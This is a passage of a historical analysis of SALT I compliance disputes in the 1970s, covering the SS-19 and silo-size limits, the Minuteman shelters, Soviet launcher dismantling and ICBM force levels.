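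Privacy also helped to protect intelligence, since any complaint about a silo revealed something about what the satellites could see. But it could not keep that information from the Soviets, who were in the room. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about American capabilities was one of the best deterrents to cheating. An intelligence officer on the American delegation advised its members on what they could safely say, and Graybeal knew of no case in which secrecy had prevented the United States from raising or defending a complaint. There was less to protect than usual in the silo dispute, because the Soviets themselves kept referring the Americans to their satellite photographs.

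Public confidence suffered as a result. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that people are more likely to believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that everything is in order. Six congressional committees received a record of any understandings the commission reached, but not the minutes of the interagency group that chose which questions to raise. Senator John Glenn feared that a president who had campaigned for a new treaty would be reluctant to complain about it, and that Congress might never hear of complaints he suppressed. Graybeal disagreed. In his experience, officials who believed in an agreement had the strongest reason to clear up doubts early, because a neglected question would eventually undermine it.

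The rule didn't keep the subject out of the newspapers either. Before the special session of 1975, several widely read American publications ran articles about the "violations" it would discuss, and the Soviets complained, particularly about items that seemed to have official backing. The State Department published its first summary of the compliance questions in February 1978, a year after closing the silo question, and the Soviets objected to that too. For most of the dispute, Americans could therefore read the accusation without the government's reasons for doubting it. Graybeal himself suggested keeping the talks private while a question was open and reconsidering whether to publish the results, which would have met much of Muskie's objection.

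### Closing the question

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had predicted in March 1975 that the matter would become clearer as the Soviets finished construction, and this seems to be roughly what happened. The two sides discussed the silos again in 1975 and 1976. The State Department said that these talks and "additional intelligence", which it did not describe, led the United States to conclude that the Soviets were using the silos as launch-control facilities. In early 1977, after further reviewing that intelligence, the American government closed the discussion on that basis. It said it would keep watching and could reopen the matter.

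The government settled for evidence of how the Soviets were using the silos and a reasonable expectation that it would notice a change. It had not found that the silos were incapable of launching a missile, and its account of how the dispute was closed does not mention the doors. Jackson's demand for proof about the future was not met, and it would not have been met for any structure that a country can convert.

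The Americans had seen the construction by satellite while it was still under way, and the Soviets had given their explanation by July 1973. The US government took almost four years, until early 1977, to satisfy itself of the silos' purpose, even though the CIA had believed the explanation from the start. A possible breach of the agreement's main rule thus remained unresolved for most of its five-year term.

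## Bigger missiles in existing silos: the SS-19 dispute

In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing some of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, a new missile nearly 50 percent larger by volume. The SS-19 went into existing silos, so Article I of the Interim Agreement, which banned new launchers, did not prohibit it. The Americans objected that the missile blurred Article II's distinction between light and heavy ICBMs. They had announced in 1972 that they would treat a missile of about this size as heavy, and the Soviets had said at the time that they disagreed.

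### From missile volume to silo size

The SS-9 was the missile that worried American officials in 1972. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the negotiations before becoming the first American commissioner, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that it was the one with the big throw-weight, and that officials were still arguing over whether it carried MIRVs. A missile with a large throw-weight can carry a more powerful warhead or more warheads. The Americans feared that the Soviets would use such missiles to destroy Minuteman silos.

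The freeze left the Soviet Union with 313 launchers for heavy missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 study. The Soviets had about 1,300 other launchers, mostly for the much smaller SS-11. If they could have put SS-9s into those silos, freezing the number of launchers would have done little to protect Minuteman.

The American delegation first proposed to count any missile larger than 70 cubic meters as heavy, a limit just above the SS-11's 69. (The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) gives the proposed limit as 79 cubic meters. The SS-19, at about 100, would have exceeded either figure.) The Soviets refused. According to Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, they argued that both sides knew what "heavy" and "light" meant and could tell the two classes apart.

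Graybeal told the senators more bluntly that the Soviets knew how big the SS-19 would be and would not accept a limit that it would break. Senator Charles Percy said the Soviets had told the Americans during the talks that a missile about halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9 was coming. Graybeal said this was a remark in a conversation between two advisers, not an official statement, but he agreed that it had led the Americans to expect larger missiles.

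On 19 May 1972, a week before the signing, Kissinger (1972) cabled Smith that the Soviets still listed the definition of heavy missiles among the unsettled issues.

After failing to limit the missiles themselves, the Americans sought a limit on silo size, which their satellites could at least check. On 22 May, a working group of two Americans and two Soviets in Helsinki wrote a sentence saying that modernization would not significantly increase the dimensions of silo launchers. Graybeal thought this was enough to keep an SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo.

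### The bargaining in Moscow

Nixon was by then in Moscow, and he and Kissinger reopened the subject with Brezhnev. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood 2010) quotes an exchange from 23 May in which Brezhnev lost his temper. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," he said, and Kissinger replied, "It is more complicated than that."

Kissinger was right, because a missile does not fill its silo. Suppose a missile two meters wide stands in a shaft three meters wide. A missile of the same length but two and a half meters wide would still fit, and it would have 56 percent more volume. The narrower gap would make the design harder if the missile lights its engines inside the silo, because the exhaust has to escape around it. A "cold launch" avoids much of this difficulty by pushing the missile out with compressed air. Colin Gray, a defense analyst whom the Heritage Foundation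 quoted in 1978, estimated that cold launch could increase the usable diameter of a silo by up to 50 percent. At the same length, a missile 50 percent wider has two and a quarter times the volume. Similarly, newer chips can raise a data center's computing power without any change to the building.

Nixon had a similar worry, though mostly about the Senate. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 23 May, he told Brezhnev that a critic could claim modernization would let a country double the size of its missiles. He said he did not know whether this was true but would have to answer it. He proposed keeping the limit on silos and adding a unilateral American statement about missile size.

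Brezhnev disliked this idea. He said that with such a statement attached, the two countries would seem to have "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington." He suggested instead that both sides agree not to significantly enlarge either the silo or the missile, and Nixon accepted. If this had gone into the final text, the SS-19 would have been very hard to justify.

Brezhnev also observed that the Helsinki wording, which allowed "modernization and replacement", seemed to let a country replace one type of missile with another of greater volume. He preferred to allow only the improvement of existing types. Nixon answered that replacing a missile would not by itself permit a larger one, which was true only if the two sides actually limited missile size. Kissinger added that they had settled on the word "replacement" in January 1971. Brezhnev dropped the point. He seems to have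 been thinking mainly of new American missiles, but his own government was about to do almost exactly what he had described.

The two leaders then haggled over the word "significant". Brezhnev asked whether it meant 5 percent or 10. Nixon wanted to stay "in the realm of 15%" and said that people would understand 10 percent but not 30. Neither man made clear whether the percentage applied to a silo's width, its depth or its volume.

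At the end of the meeting, Kissinger asked whether they could instruct the delegations in Helsinki to limit both silos and missiles. Brezhnev spent about four minutes on the telephone, then said he had been able to reach only one of his colleagues. He said they should leave the Helsinki text as it was for the moment, covering only silos.

The limit on missiles was dropped within the next two days. On 25 May Kissinger met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that Kissinger arrived with Washington's approval of a Soviet formula that barred any increase in silo size. Gromyko then announced, as a concession to the Americans, that silos would not be "substantially" increased. Kissinger objected, "You're not making a concession, you are withdrawing from an agreed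 position."

He asked whether the Soviets would say 10 to 15 percent, and Gromyko said that in general they would. But when they resumed at 11:30 that night, Gromyko called the idea extremely complicated. Smirnov asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent. Kissinger said the Americans had not insisted on a volume limit, although the two sides had discussed one. He would accept the word "significantly" if they could attach a figure to it.

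The meeting broke up after midnight without agreement, and Kissinger told Nixon that only the Soviets could end the impasse. The Soviets evidently did so within the day, because the two leaders signed on 26 May. The agreed statement on silo dimensions kept the word "significantly". In a common understanding, the delegations defined a significant increase as one greater than 10 to 15 percent of the present dimensions.

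The Soviets had offered a complete ban on enlarging silos, then withdrew the offer after the Americans accepted it. This suggests, but does not prove, that they already expected to need some extra room. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that their wavering showed the question had been a close call for them.

### Fifteen percent of what?

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π/4 times the square of its diameter times its depth. Because the diameter enters the formula twice, widening a silo adds more volume than deepening it by the same percentage:

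- 15 percent deeper: 1.15, or 15 percent more volume
- 15 percent wider: 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32, or 32 percent more volume
- 15 percent deeper and wider: 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52, or 52 percent more volume

A 10 percent increase, the lower end of the range, adds 10, 21 or 33 percent to a silo's volume when applied to one, two or three dimensions. The common understanding could therefore have allowed between a tenth and a half more volume, depending on which percentage applied and to how many dimensions. Nixon had told Brezhnev that the public would not understand 30 percent, and widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by more than that.

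American officials favored a strict reading. Paul Nitze, a member of the delegation, told the Senate in 1972 that the background to the negotiations made the meaning clear: a country could increase a silo's depth or diameter by up to 15 percent, or possibly some combination of the two, but could not increase both by 15 percent. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 study pointed out that the words could also be read to allow 15 percent in both, which would increase the silo's volume by 52 percent. Nitze's interpretation is plausible, but he relied on the negotiating history because the text did not settle the matter.

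The Soviets were willing to accept less than 52 percent. In Moscow in January 1976, Brezhnev offered Kissinger, by then secretary of state, a more precise rule for SALT II. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed to cap the increase in a silo's original volume at 32 percent and let each side choose whether to deepen the silo, widen it or do both. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone produces that 32 percent increase in volume, and Gromyko said that the Interim Agreement was the starting point.

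Kissinger said that if a country deepened a silo by 15 percent, it could still widen it by 5 to 7 percent (the correct figure is about 7). Gromyko corrected him on another point, saying that a country could instead use the whole allowance on depth and make the silo 32 percent deeper. This was more than twice the increase in depth that the 1972 rule allowed under any interpretation. Kissinger joked that Gromyko wanted to dig toward China, but he accepted the proposal as part of a package.

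Article IV(4) of the 1979 treaty adopts the 32 percent cap (American Presidency Project copy). The table compares this cap with the two readings of the 1972 rule, using 15 percent as the 1972 limit.

| Change to the silo | Added volume | 1972 rule, one dimension only | 1972 rule, each dimension | SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 15% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 15% wider | 32% | Allowed | Allowed | At the limit |
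| 15% deeper, 7% wider | 32% | Arguable | Allowed | At the limit |
| 32% deeper | 32% | Barred | Barred | At the limit |
| 15% deeper, 15% wider | 52% | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

Kissinger had also insisted that a country could use the allowance only once. Otherwise, two successive 32 percent increases would add 74 percent. The negotiators dealt with this by defining a silo's "original" size as its internal dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later.

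### The SS-19 arrives

On 26 May 1972, the last day of the negotiations, the American delegation issued a unilateral statement regretting that the Soviets would not agree on a common definition of a heavy missile. It said the United States would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, which was the SS-11. The delegation also said it assumed the Soviets would give "due account" to this view, but the Soviets made clear that they did not share it.

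The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, less than a year later. They began deploying it in 1974, and the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975. In 1979, Percy asked the witnesses why this had taken so long. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, answered that the agency could not work out the missile's volume with any precision until some time after the tests began. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem.

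The eventual estimate put the SS-19 at about 100 cubic meters, 45 percent more than the SS-11, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 figures. (*SALT I Revisited* says more than 60 percent, which does not fit those figures.) A missile with 45 percent more volume does not need a much larger silo. If it is enlarged evenly in every direction, it is only 13 percent longer and wider. A silo 15 percent deeper and wider could therefore have held the new missile even if the old one had fitted as tightly as possible. If there was some slack around the old missile, the silo would have needed to grow less.

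According to the Heritage Foundation, American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. The SS-19 also did not depend on the new cold-launch technique. Gray noted that the missile lit its engines in the silo in the conventional way.

The Americans therefore could not accuse the Soviets of breaching the silo limit. They told the Soviets in the commission that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the American unilateral statement. According to the State Department's 1979 report, they did this to emphasize how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered to the United States, both under the existing agreement and in SALT II.

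The commission never resolved the complaint. The SALT II delegations were already negotiating a dividing line between light and heavy missiles, so the two governments moved the whole question to those talks. Graybeal approved, because a government that negotiates the same issue in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice."

Brezhnev also complained about bigger missiles in old silos. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Kissinger in a later talk that the Americans were fitting a larger Minuteman into their existing silos, "though with some violations". He did not explain there what the violations were, but the United States was certainly using the freedom to modernize that it too had wanted in 1972.

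### Broken promise or broken assumption?

Few close observers of the dispute thought the Soviets had violated the text of the agreement. The State Department said that the SS-19's size was not a violation. Gray, a critic of SALT, thought the limits did not meaningfully restrict the size of light missiles, and that the Soviets were violating only an American understanding of what "light" meant. The Heritage Foundation agreed in 1978 that the new missiles violated the spirit of the agreement, as Americans defined it, but not its letter.

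A lawyer could have tried to argue that the SS-19 violated the agreement, because Article II did not define "heavy" and Brezhnev had summed up the emerging deal on 23 May as no significant increase in the size of silos and missiles. But he had also said that he needed to consult his colleagues, and three days later he signed a text that limited only the size of silos. Nixon and Kissinger knew that it did not limit the size of missiles.

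The critics had a better case about what the Nixon administration had told Congress. At a White House briefing on 15 June 1972, Kissinger told members of Congress that the agreement prohibited converting light ICBMs into heavy missiles, and that "verifiable provisions and criteria", specifically the ban on significantly enlarging silos, reinforced this prohibition. He told reporters the same day that if the Soviets challenged numbers on which the Americans had left "absolutely no doubt", they would threaten the whole new relationship between the two countries. Listeners could have concluded that the agreement ruled out a much larger replacement for the SS-11.

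Graybeal faced the resulting anger when he went to Congress to explain the SS-19. His questioner told him that even if the missile did not technically violate the agreement, it surely violated the agreement as the administration had presented it. Graybeal conceded that some of the explanations in 1972 had implied that the unilateral statement, together with other measures, would control the problem. But he maintained that an administration's presentation to Congress could only help explain an agreement's language, not change what the other country had accepted. He called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention that meant little, if anything, to the Soviets.

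*SALT I Revisited* claimed that the American negotiators had believed both sides accepted the general definition. Graybeal denied this. He said the silo limit did not solve the SS-19 problem and "no one should have dreamed that it solved it." The Moscow transcripts mostly support him, at least on Nixon and Kissinger. Nixon asked for a limit on missiles because he saw that a limit on silos might not be enough, and two days later Kissinger told the Soviets that he was not insisting on the missile limit.

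The administration had not completely hidden the disagreement either. Smith told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the Soviets had rejected a numerical definition, and *SALT I Revisited* took its account of the Soviet argument from his testimony. The senators could have found the gap, but Kissinger did not encourage them to look for it in his briefing.

So Graybeal was right on the law. The silo limit also seems to have achieved its original purpose of keeping SS-9s out of SS-11 silos, since the dispute was never about that. The Americans had wanted it to do more, and they let Congress think it would. The Soviets took advantage of an omission they had insisted on and the Americans had knowingly accepted.

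### What unilateral statements were worth

Percy asked why the United States had issued a statement about heavy missiles if it was not willing to stick by it. Graybeal answered that the United States had failed to get an agreement and had nothing else. A government usually makes such a statement after failing to win the point in negotiations, so the statement records the other side's refusal as much as the government's own position.

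Graybeal thought the American statement clearly had no effect in the case of the SS-19. He thought the American warning against deploying mobile ICBMs might or might not have influenced the Soviets, who had tested the SS-16 and could have deployed it.

Graybeal acknowledged that a third statement "may have hurt" the United States. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defense radars "in an ABM mode", meaning as part of a defense against long-range missiles. In the statement, made in April 1972, the Americans said they interpreted this restriction as not applying to radars used for range safety or for taking measurements at a test range. In 1973 and 1974 they saw signs that the radar of the Soviet SA-5 air-defense system was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When they complained, the Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation.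 The activity stopped soon afterward, but the American statement had given the Soviets a justification for it.

Robert Buchheim, his successor, had noticed the same habit. The Soviets did not consider themselves bound by American unilateral statements, but he said they paid close attention to them. When defending their conduct, they took care to describe it in terms consistent with the statements, without ever mentioning them.

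Senator Jacob Javits suggested a better use for unilateral statements. A country can announce what it intends to do and say that it believes the treaty permits this. If the other side then ratifies without objecting, it has a weak basis for complaining later. The witnesses agreed that this could be useful. Such a statement does not depend on the other country's cooperation, whereas the United States used its heavy-missile statement to ask the Soviets to restrain themselves.

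Senator John Glenn was worried because Carter administration officials had testified that the Soviets had accepted some of the American statements on SALT II by staying silent. Graybeal warned that silence does not mean agreement and leaves the other side as free as possible to act later. Senator Edmund Muskie suspected that politicians would keep making such statements anyway, because they reassure the public and might win a vote or two on the Senate floor.

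### The definition in SALT II

The two countries finally agreed on a definition of a heavy missile as part of the January 1976 package. The Soviets had wanted to define it by launch-weight alone, the weight of the fully loaded missile. The Americans wanted to include throw-weight, since better engines or a lighter structure can let a missile deliver more without weighing more. Brezhnev agreed to use both measures in return for the 32 percent rule on silos.

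Article II(7) of the 1979 treaty classes an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM in service on the date of signature. An agreed statement defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the warhead-carrying reentry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any devices for getting past defenses. A common understanding identifies the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile by both measures. The SS-19, which the United States would have classed as heavy in 1972, thus set the upper weight limits for light missiles.

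The definition did not depend on silo size, and it closed the gap between the largest light missile and the smallest heavy one. But it came too late to affect the SS-19, and it contained no numbers. The limit was the SS-19's weight, which the Soviets knew but the Americans had to estimate.

The United States responded with another unilateral statement, announcing that it would limit its own new light ICBM to 90,000 kilograms of launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight. The Soviets said nothing. Glenn complained that the Americans had "gone down the same track a second time" by putting figures on the SS-19 that the Soviets had not confirmed. McCrory replied that the figures applied only to the American missile. Graybeal thought the figures would be a good defense if the Soviets ever objected to the American missile, because the United States had told them in advance what it was going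 to do.

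## Covered silos and late dismantling

In 1973 American crews began putting prefabricated buildings of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman silos while working on them. Soviet satellites could photograph the buildings but not the work inside, and the Soviet Union complained that the Americans were breaking Article V's ban on deliberate concealment. In 1976 the Soviets fell behind in destroying the old launchers they had to give up in exchange for new submarine missiles. Both disputes involved launchers whose locations the other side already knew. The first was over what a country may cover at a silo, and the second was over how thoroughly it must dismantle a launcher before the launcher stops counting under the agreement.

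### The Minuteman shelters

American crews had used shelters over Minuteman silos since 1962, according to the State Department report that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted in 1979. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, and the 1973 model was nearly four times the size of the larger ones. Between four and twelve of the new shelters were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather. A Defense Department paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, instead lists eight shelters of the new design, in use from 1972.

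The crews were strengthening the silos against nuclear attack. The Defense Department said they needed suitable conditions for concrete to cure and bond and for some of the welding.

The crews had only a dozen shelters for more than 1,000 launchers, but they kept moving the shelters from silo to silo. If eight shelters were in constant use and each stayed on a silo for three weeks, they would cover about 140 silos a year. General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected the program to run until 1982.

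The shelters could not affect the count of silos, but they could hide whether a crew was enlarging a silo by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent, or which missile the crew was installing. Once the crew finished and removed the shelter, a satellite could photograph only a closed lid.

The Soviets first complained about the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973. Brezhnev raised the issue with Ford at Vladivostok in November 1974, and the Soviet delegates brought it to the Standing Consultative Commission in January 1975. They said the shelters hid activity from Soviet satellites and should be removed. The Americans replied that the shelters were there only to keep out the weather.

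In private, American officials were less comfortable. "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose," Kissinger told the National Security Council in March 1975. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the United States could do without the shelters. Brown offered to modify them so crews could take the roofs off in daylight and good weather, for about $750,000. Satellites needed daylight and clear skies anyway, so this would have given the Soviets most of what they wanted. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, suggested inviting the Soviets to inspect the shelters, but Kissinger wanted to save on-site inspection for something more important.

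In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification by satellite. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters, which were still about twice as large as the largest ones of the 1960s, also impeded verification. The Americans answered that they had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do more.

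The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, about six years after the first complaint, because of a problem in the SALT II talks. The new treaty was going to limit missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviets said in November 1978 that they had trouble telling silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. They said the shelters made this harder. The two countries signed the treaty in June 1979.

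Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, thought the shelters were the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviets had made.

### Nets and "current practices"

The Americans also complained about covers. They had seen Soviet concealment increase substantially during 1974, and at the special session in early 1975 they cited three examples: activity at a missile test range, a cover at a range for testing missile defenses, and covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction. The Soviets said they had always built submarines this way and that American shipyards used covers too. By April, American analysts had concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer spreading, so the United States dropped the subject for the time being.

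It was often hard to tell what these covers had hidden, even after the Soviets removed them. At the March 1975 meeting, Colby showed Ford a photograph of a net over a revetment, a protective embankment, at a Soviet test site. The Soviets had since removed the net, and Ford asked what they had been hiding. Duckett, Colby's colleague at the CIA, said there was only the revetment; whatever had been under the net was movable.

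In early 1977 the Soviets put a large net over a test silo that they were converting. The Americans objected that a net could hide an increase in a silo's dimensions. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to what they were doing, but they later took the net down. The Heritage Foundation presumed that the silo was at Plesetsk, where the Soviets had tested the mobile SS-16 missile. It suggested, without giving evidence, that the Soviets might have removed the net because they had already learned what they needed.

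Both sides could cite Article V's exemption for current practices in their defense. The Americans could say they had been putting shelters over silos for ten years before signing. But a shelter of 2,700 square feet hides much more than one of 700. Whether the new shelters continued an old practice depended on whether that practice was defined as using shelters of any size or only small ones.

The Soviets could have made much the same argument for their net. Duckett had pointed out in 1975 that they had used similar nets at the test center before SALT I and could therefore say they were not changing their practices. The exemption also covered conversion work, which they were doing at the silo in 1977.

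The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) does not list the practices in use when the two sides signed it. Each government could consult its own old photographs, but the two had no shared record of the usual size of shelters and nets in May 1972.

The Heritage Foundation wrote that the exemption "virtually invites circumvention", and argued that a country covering something should have to prove it is hiding nothing illegal. Graybeal defended the vague wording. He thought a precise definition of concealment would have made it harder to challenge the Soviets over new methods, and would have told them what American intelligence most needed to see.

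The two cases partly support him. Neither government admitted a violation, but the Soviets removed their net, and the Americans shrank their shelters and then stopped using them. But the Americans kept the shelters for most of the time they wanted them. A complaint under Article V could embarrass the other side into changing its behavior, but could not force a quick change.

In SALT II the two countries adopted a simpler rule, agreeing not to cover ICBM silo launchers with shelters that impeded verification by satellite. A country complaining about a shelter would no longer have to show that the other side meant to hide something or had not used such shelters before 1972. It would still have to show that the shelter impeded verification, and the two governments had already disagreed on that point when the Americans made their shelters smaller.

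### How to destroy a launcher

For each submarine launch tube beyond the 740th, the Soviets had to give up an older launcher. They chose SS-7 and SS-8 ICBM launchers, some in silos and some on soft pads. If they had kept these, each new submarine would have added to their total force.

The Standing Consultative Commission worked out procedures for dismantling the old launchers, and Kissinger and Gromyko signed them on 3 July 1974. The Soviets had to finish dismantling within four months of the day the replacement submarine left port for sea trials.

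The governments kept the procedures secret at the Soviets' request, but a declassified CIA report, *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), quotes much of the text. The procedures required that a dismantled launcher be unusable, that satellites be able to detect any attempt to restore it, and that the time needed to restore it "not be substantially less than the time required for new construction".

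The last of these tests removed any advantage in keeping a dismantled silo. Repairing it would take about as long as digging a new one, so the other side would have about as much time to notice. The signed text allowed reactivation to be a little quicker than new construction, but American officials sometimes described the test as stricter. Graybeal said the launcher must not be able to fire a missile again in less time than it took to build a new launcher, and the State Department wrote that reactivation should take "substantially more time".

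At every site, crews had to take away the missiles, warheads and mobile equipment, and dismantle the fixed equipment for raising, fueling and launching missiles. The other requirements depended on the type of launcher:

- At a soft pad, crews had to make the control bunker and an area at least 20 meters across around the launch stand unusable, and remove the fuel tanks. After six months they could cover the places with earth.
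- At a silo, they had to dismantle or destroy the door, its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the structure at the top of the shaft, and remove the dismantled parts from the site. They then had to leave the silo open for six months before filling it in.

The six months gave satellites many chances to photograph the open shaft. Graybeal said the Americans got about 80 percent of the detailed requirements they first asked for. They could be strict because only the Soviets were dismantling anything.

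### The lapse of 1976

The Soviets passed 740 submarine tubes by August 1975. American analysts expected them to report being six over, but the Soviets reported 23. The Americans checked and found the Soviet figure was right. The main difficulty was knowing when a submarine had begun sea trials, which the analysts sometimes had to estimate from how long it had been in the water. The columnist Jack Anderson later presented the episode as cheating. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that it was not, because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers by then.

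The Soviets did miss a deadline in early 1976, when they failed to finish dismantling most of the launchers that were due within the required four months. The Americans saw that this was likely and decided to complain, but in early April, before they did, the Soviets acknowledged that they were late and said they would finish by 1 June. According to Graybeal, they gave technical reasons; Anderson wrote that they blamed the winter. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, thought the admission had been difficult for them and must have needed approval from the top leadership.

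The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was done, and the Soviets agreed. This was a sensible remedy because it delayed the new weapons that the Soviets were supposed to be giving up old ones to get. They seem to have complied. The CIA estimated that the next such submarine began its trials in early June.

The published figures for the lapse do not quite match:

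| Date in 1976 | Launchers due | Launchers finished | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 March | 51 | 8 | CIA |
| Early 1976 | 51 | 10 (41 late) | State Department |
| March | 50 | 9 (41 late) | Jack Anderson |
| 1 June | 51 | 51 | Soviet notification |
| 28 September | 51 | 61 | Soviet notification |
| Early October | 67 | At least 39 fully, 20 more nearly | CIA |

The first three rows differ by only one or two launchers. The CIA's eight was its own count on a particular date, while the State Department's 41 was the number the Soviets admitted were late. The Soviets may have dismantled two more by their deadline, or counted two as dismantled that the CIA considered unfinished. By any of these figures, at least four-fifths of the launchers were late.

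The number of launchers the Soviets had to finish dismantling rose by 16, to 67, in early October because the submarine that had begun its trials in early June carried 16 tubes. The CIA believed that four other submarines, with a total of 56 tubes, had begun trials or would begin them by the end of October. The Soviets therefore had to have finished or started dismantling 123 launchers. The CIA could see dismantling, finished or in progress, at sites with 108. The difference of 15 is about the number of tubes on the last submarine, which the CIA had not yet confirmed was at sea.

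The October count is harder to reconcile with the notification of 1 June, in which the Soviets said that all 51 launchers had been dismantled or destroyed in accordance with the procedures. Four months later the CIA could confirm this for only 39 of the larger group of 67, so at least 12 of the original 51 still fell short or remained unconfirmed. For another 20 launchers the work was essentially complete, but crews had left equipment or dismantled parts at the sites. Some or all of the remaining eight may have belonged to the group that had only just come due.

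Anderson called the June notification an outright lie. The CIA's figures suggest it was at least inaccurate, although by October much of the remaining work was cleanup. The Soviets had made a similar report before. After the 1974 procedures took effect, they said they had properly dismantled their surplus missile-defense test launchers, but the Americans found that several did not fully meet the rules.

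The State Department's public account was more favorable to the Soviets. The department said they had met both conditions, the June deadline and the halt in sea trials, before mentioning "minor procedural discrepancies". This account is accurate if the aim was to put the launchers out of action, but not if the Soviets had to complete every step in the procedures.

### A violation, but of what?

Graybeal told the senators that the missed deadline was a clear violation of the procedures and the only violation he knew of. The two sides had agreed on a four-month period and on when it began, and the Soviets admitted that they had missed the deadline. In the other disputes, the two sides could argue about what "heavy", "significantly" or "deliberate" meant.

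He also said at the hearing that he knew of no case in which the Soviets had violated the SALT I agreements. He was distinguishing the Interim Agreement from the procedures for carrying it out. Senator Edmund Muskie doubted that the distinction was so clear, and asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory said he was not a lawyer. Graybeal replied that the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement, but did not say that breaking them violated the 1972 agreement.

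Muskie had a good point. In one of the 1972 agreed statements, the parties had promised to finish dismantling in "the shortest possible agreed period of time", and they later set that period at four months. So a launcher that was late under the procedures was also late under the agreed statement.

The officials had better support for their claim that the Soviets had never exceeded the ceiling on launchers. McCrory explained that having more operational launchers than the ceiling allowed would have violated the agreement itself, and said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever done so. A silo without its door and launch tube cannot fire a missile, even if the crew has not yet hauled away the scrap, so the Soviets could finish dismantling a site months late and still have disabled the launcher on time.

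Censors removed much of the detail from this part of the hearing, so the published transcript does not show how far dismantling had gone at each of the 41 late launchers. But even if all 41 had still worked, they would have added only about 2.5 percent to a force of about 1,600 Soviet ICBM launchers.

Graybeal thought the United States was spending too much intelligence effort on the last details of nearly demolished sites. The Heritage Foundation worried that the Soviets would take small advantages wherever they thought the Americans had stopped looking closely. Both concerns are reasonable. Leftover pipes at an SS-7 site did not matter much militarily, but the Americans had insisted on the detailed rules and would have found it awkward to ignore them as soon as the Soviets did not fully meet them.

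### The Atlas and Titan I launchers

The Soviets could also point to 177 American launchers that did not meet these rules. The United States had built them for its early Atlas and Titan I missiles and had retired them all by the end of 1966. In February 1975 the Soviets complained in the commission that the Americans had dismantled these launchers so little that they could reactivate them much faster than they could build new ones. Counting the 177 would have raised the American total of 1,054 by about 17 percent.

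The Americans replied that they had retired the launchers years before the Interim Agreement, so neither the agreement nor the 1974 procedures applied. They also gave the Soviets information about the sites. According to the Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded, salvagers had stripped all but five of the launchers, and the silo lids and doors were welded shut. More than 85 percent of the launchers were no longer under federal control. Senator Frank Church of Idaho said the owner of one silo in his state used it to store pesticides and other poisons.

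Graybeal thought the Soviets knew the launchers were useless and had complained about them to "keep the scorecard even". He said they could look up the sales in county records or walk up to the sites. Buchheim agreed that they could, but said they would never accept this as a substitute for checking by satellite. He was also more understanding of their complaint. He said some of the launchers were still substantially intact and that Americans saw nothing wrong with setting them aside "because we are the good guys".

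The discussion stopped in mid-1975 without a formal resolution. According to Graybeal, the Soviets would not drop the matter while other complaints were open. The two sides settled it in SALT II, which specifically exempted the 177 launchers from dismantling.

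## Missile forces under the freeze, 1972 to 1986

Between 1972 and 1982 the Soviet Union cut its ICBM launchers by about 8 percent but roughly quadrupled the number of warheads on them. The United States kept almost the same number of launchers and added about 500 warheads. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both countries could add them without breaking the ban on new silos.

### Launchers and warheads

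| | 1972 | 1977 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,049 |
| US ICBM warheads | 1,644 | 2,144 | 2,139 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, newer types | 1,293 | 1,416 | 1,398 |
| Soviet ICBM warheads, newer types | 1,293 | about 3,160 | about 5,900 |

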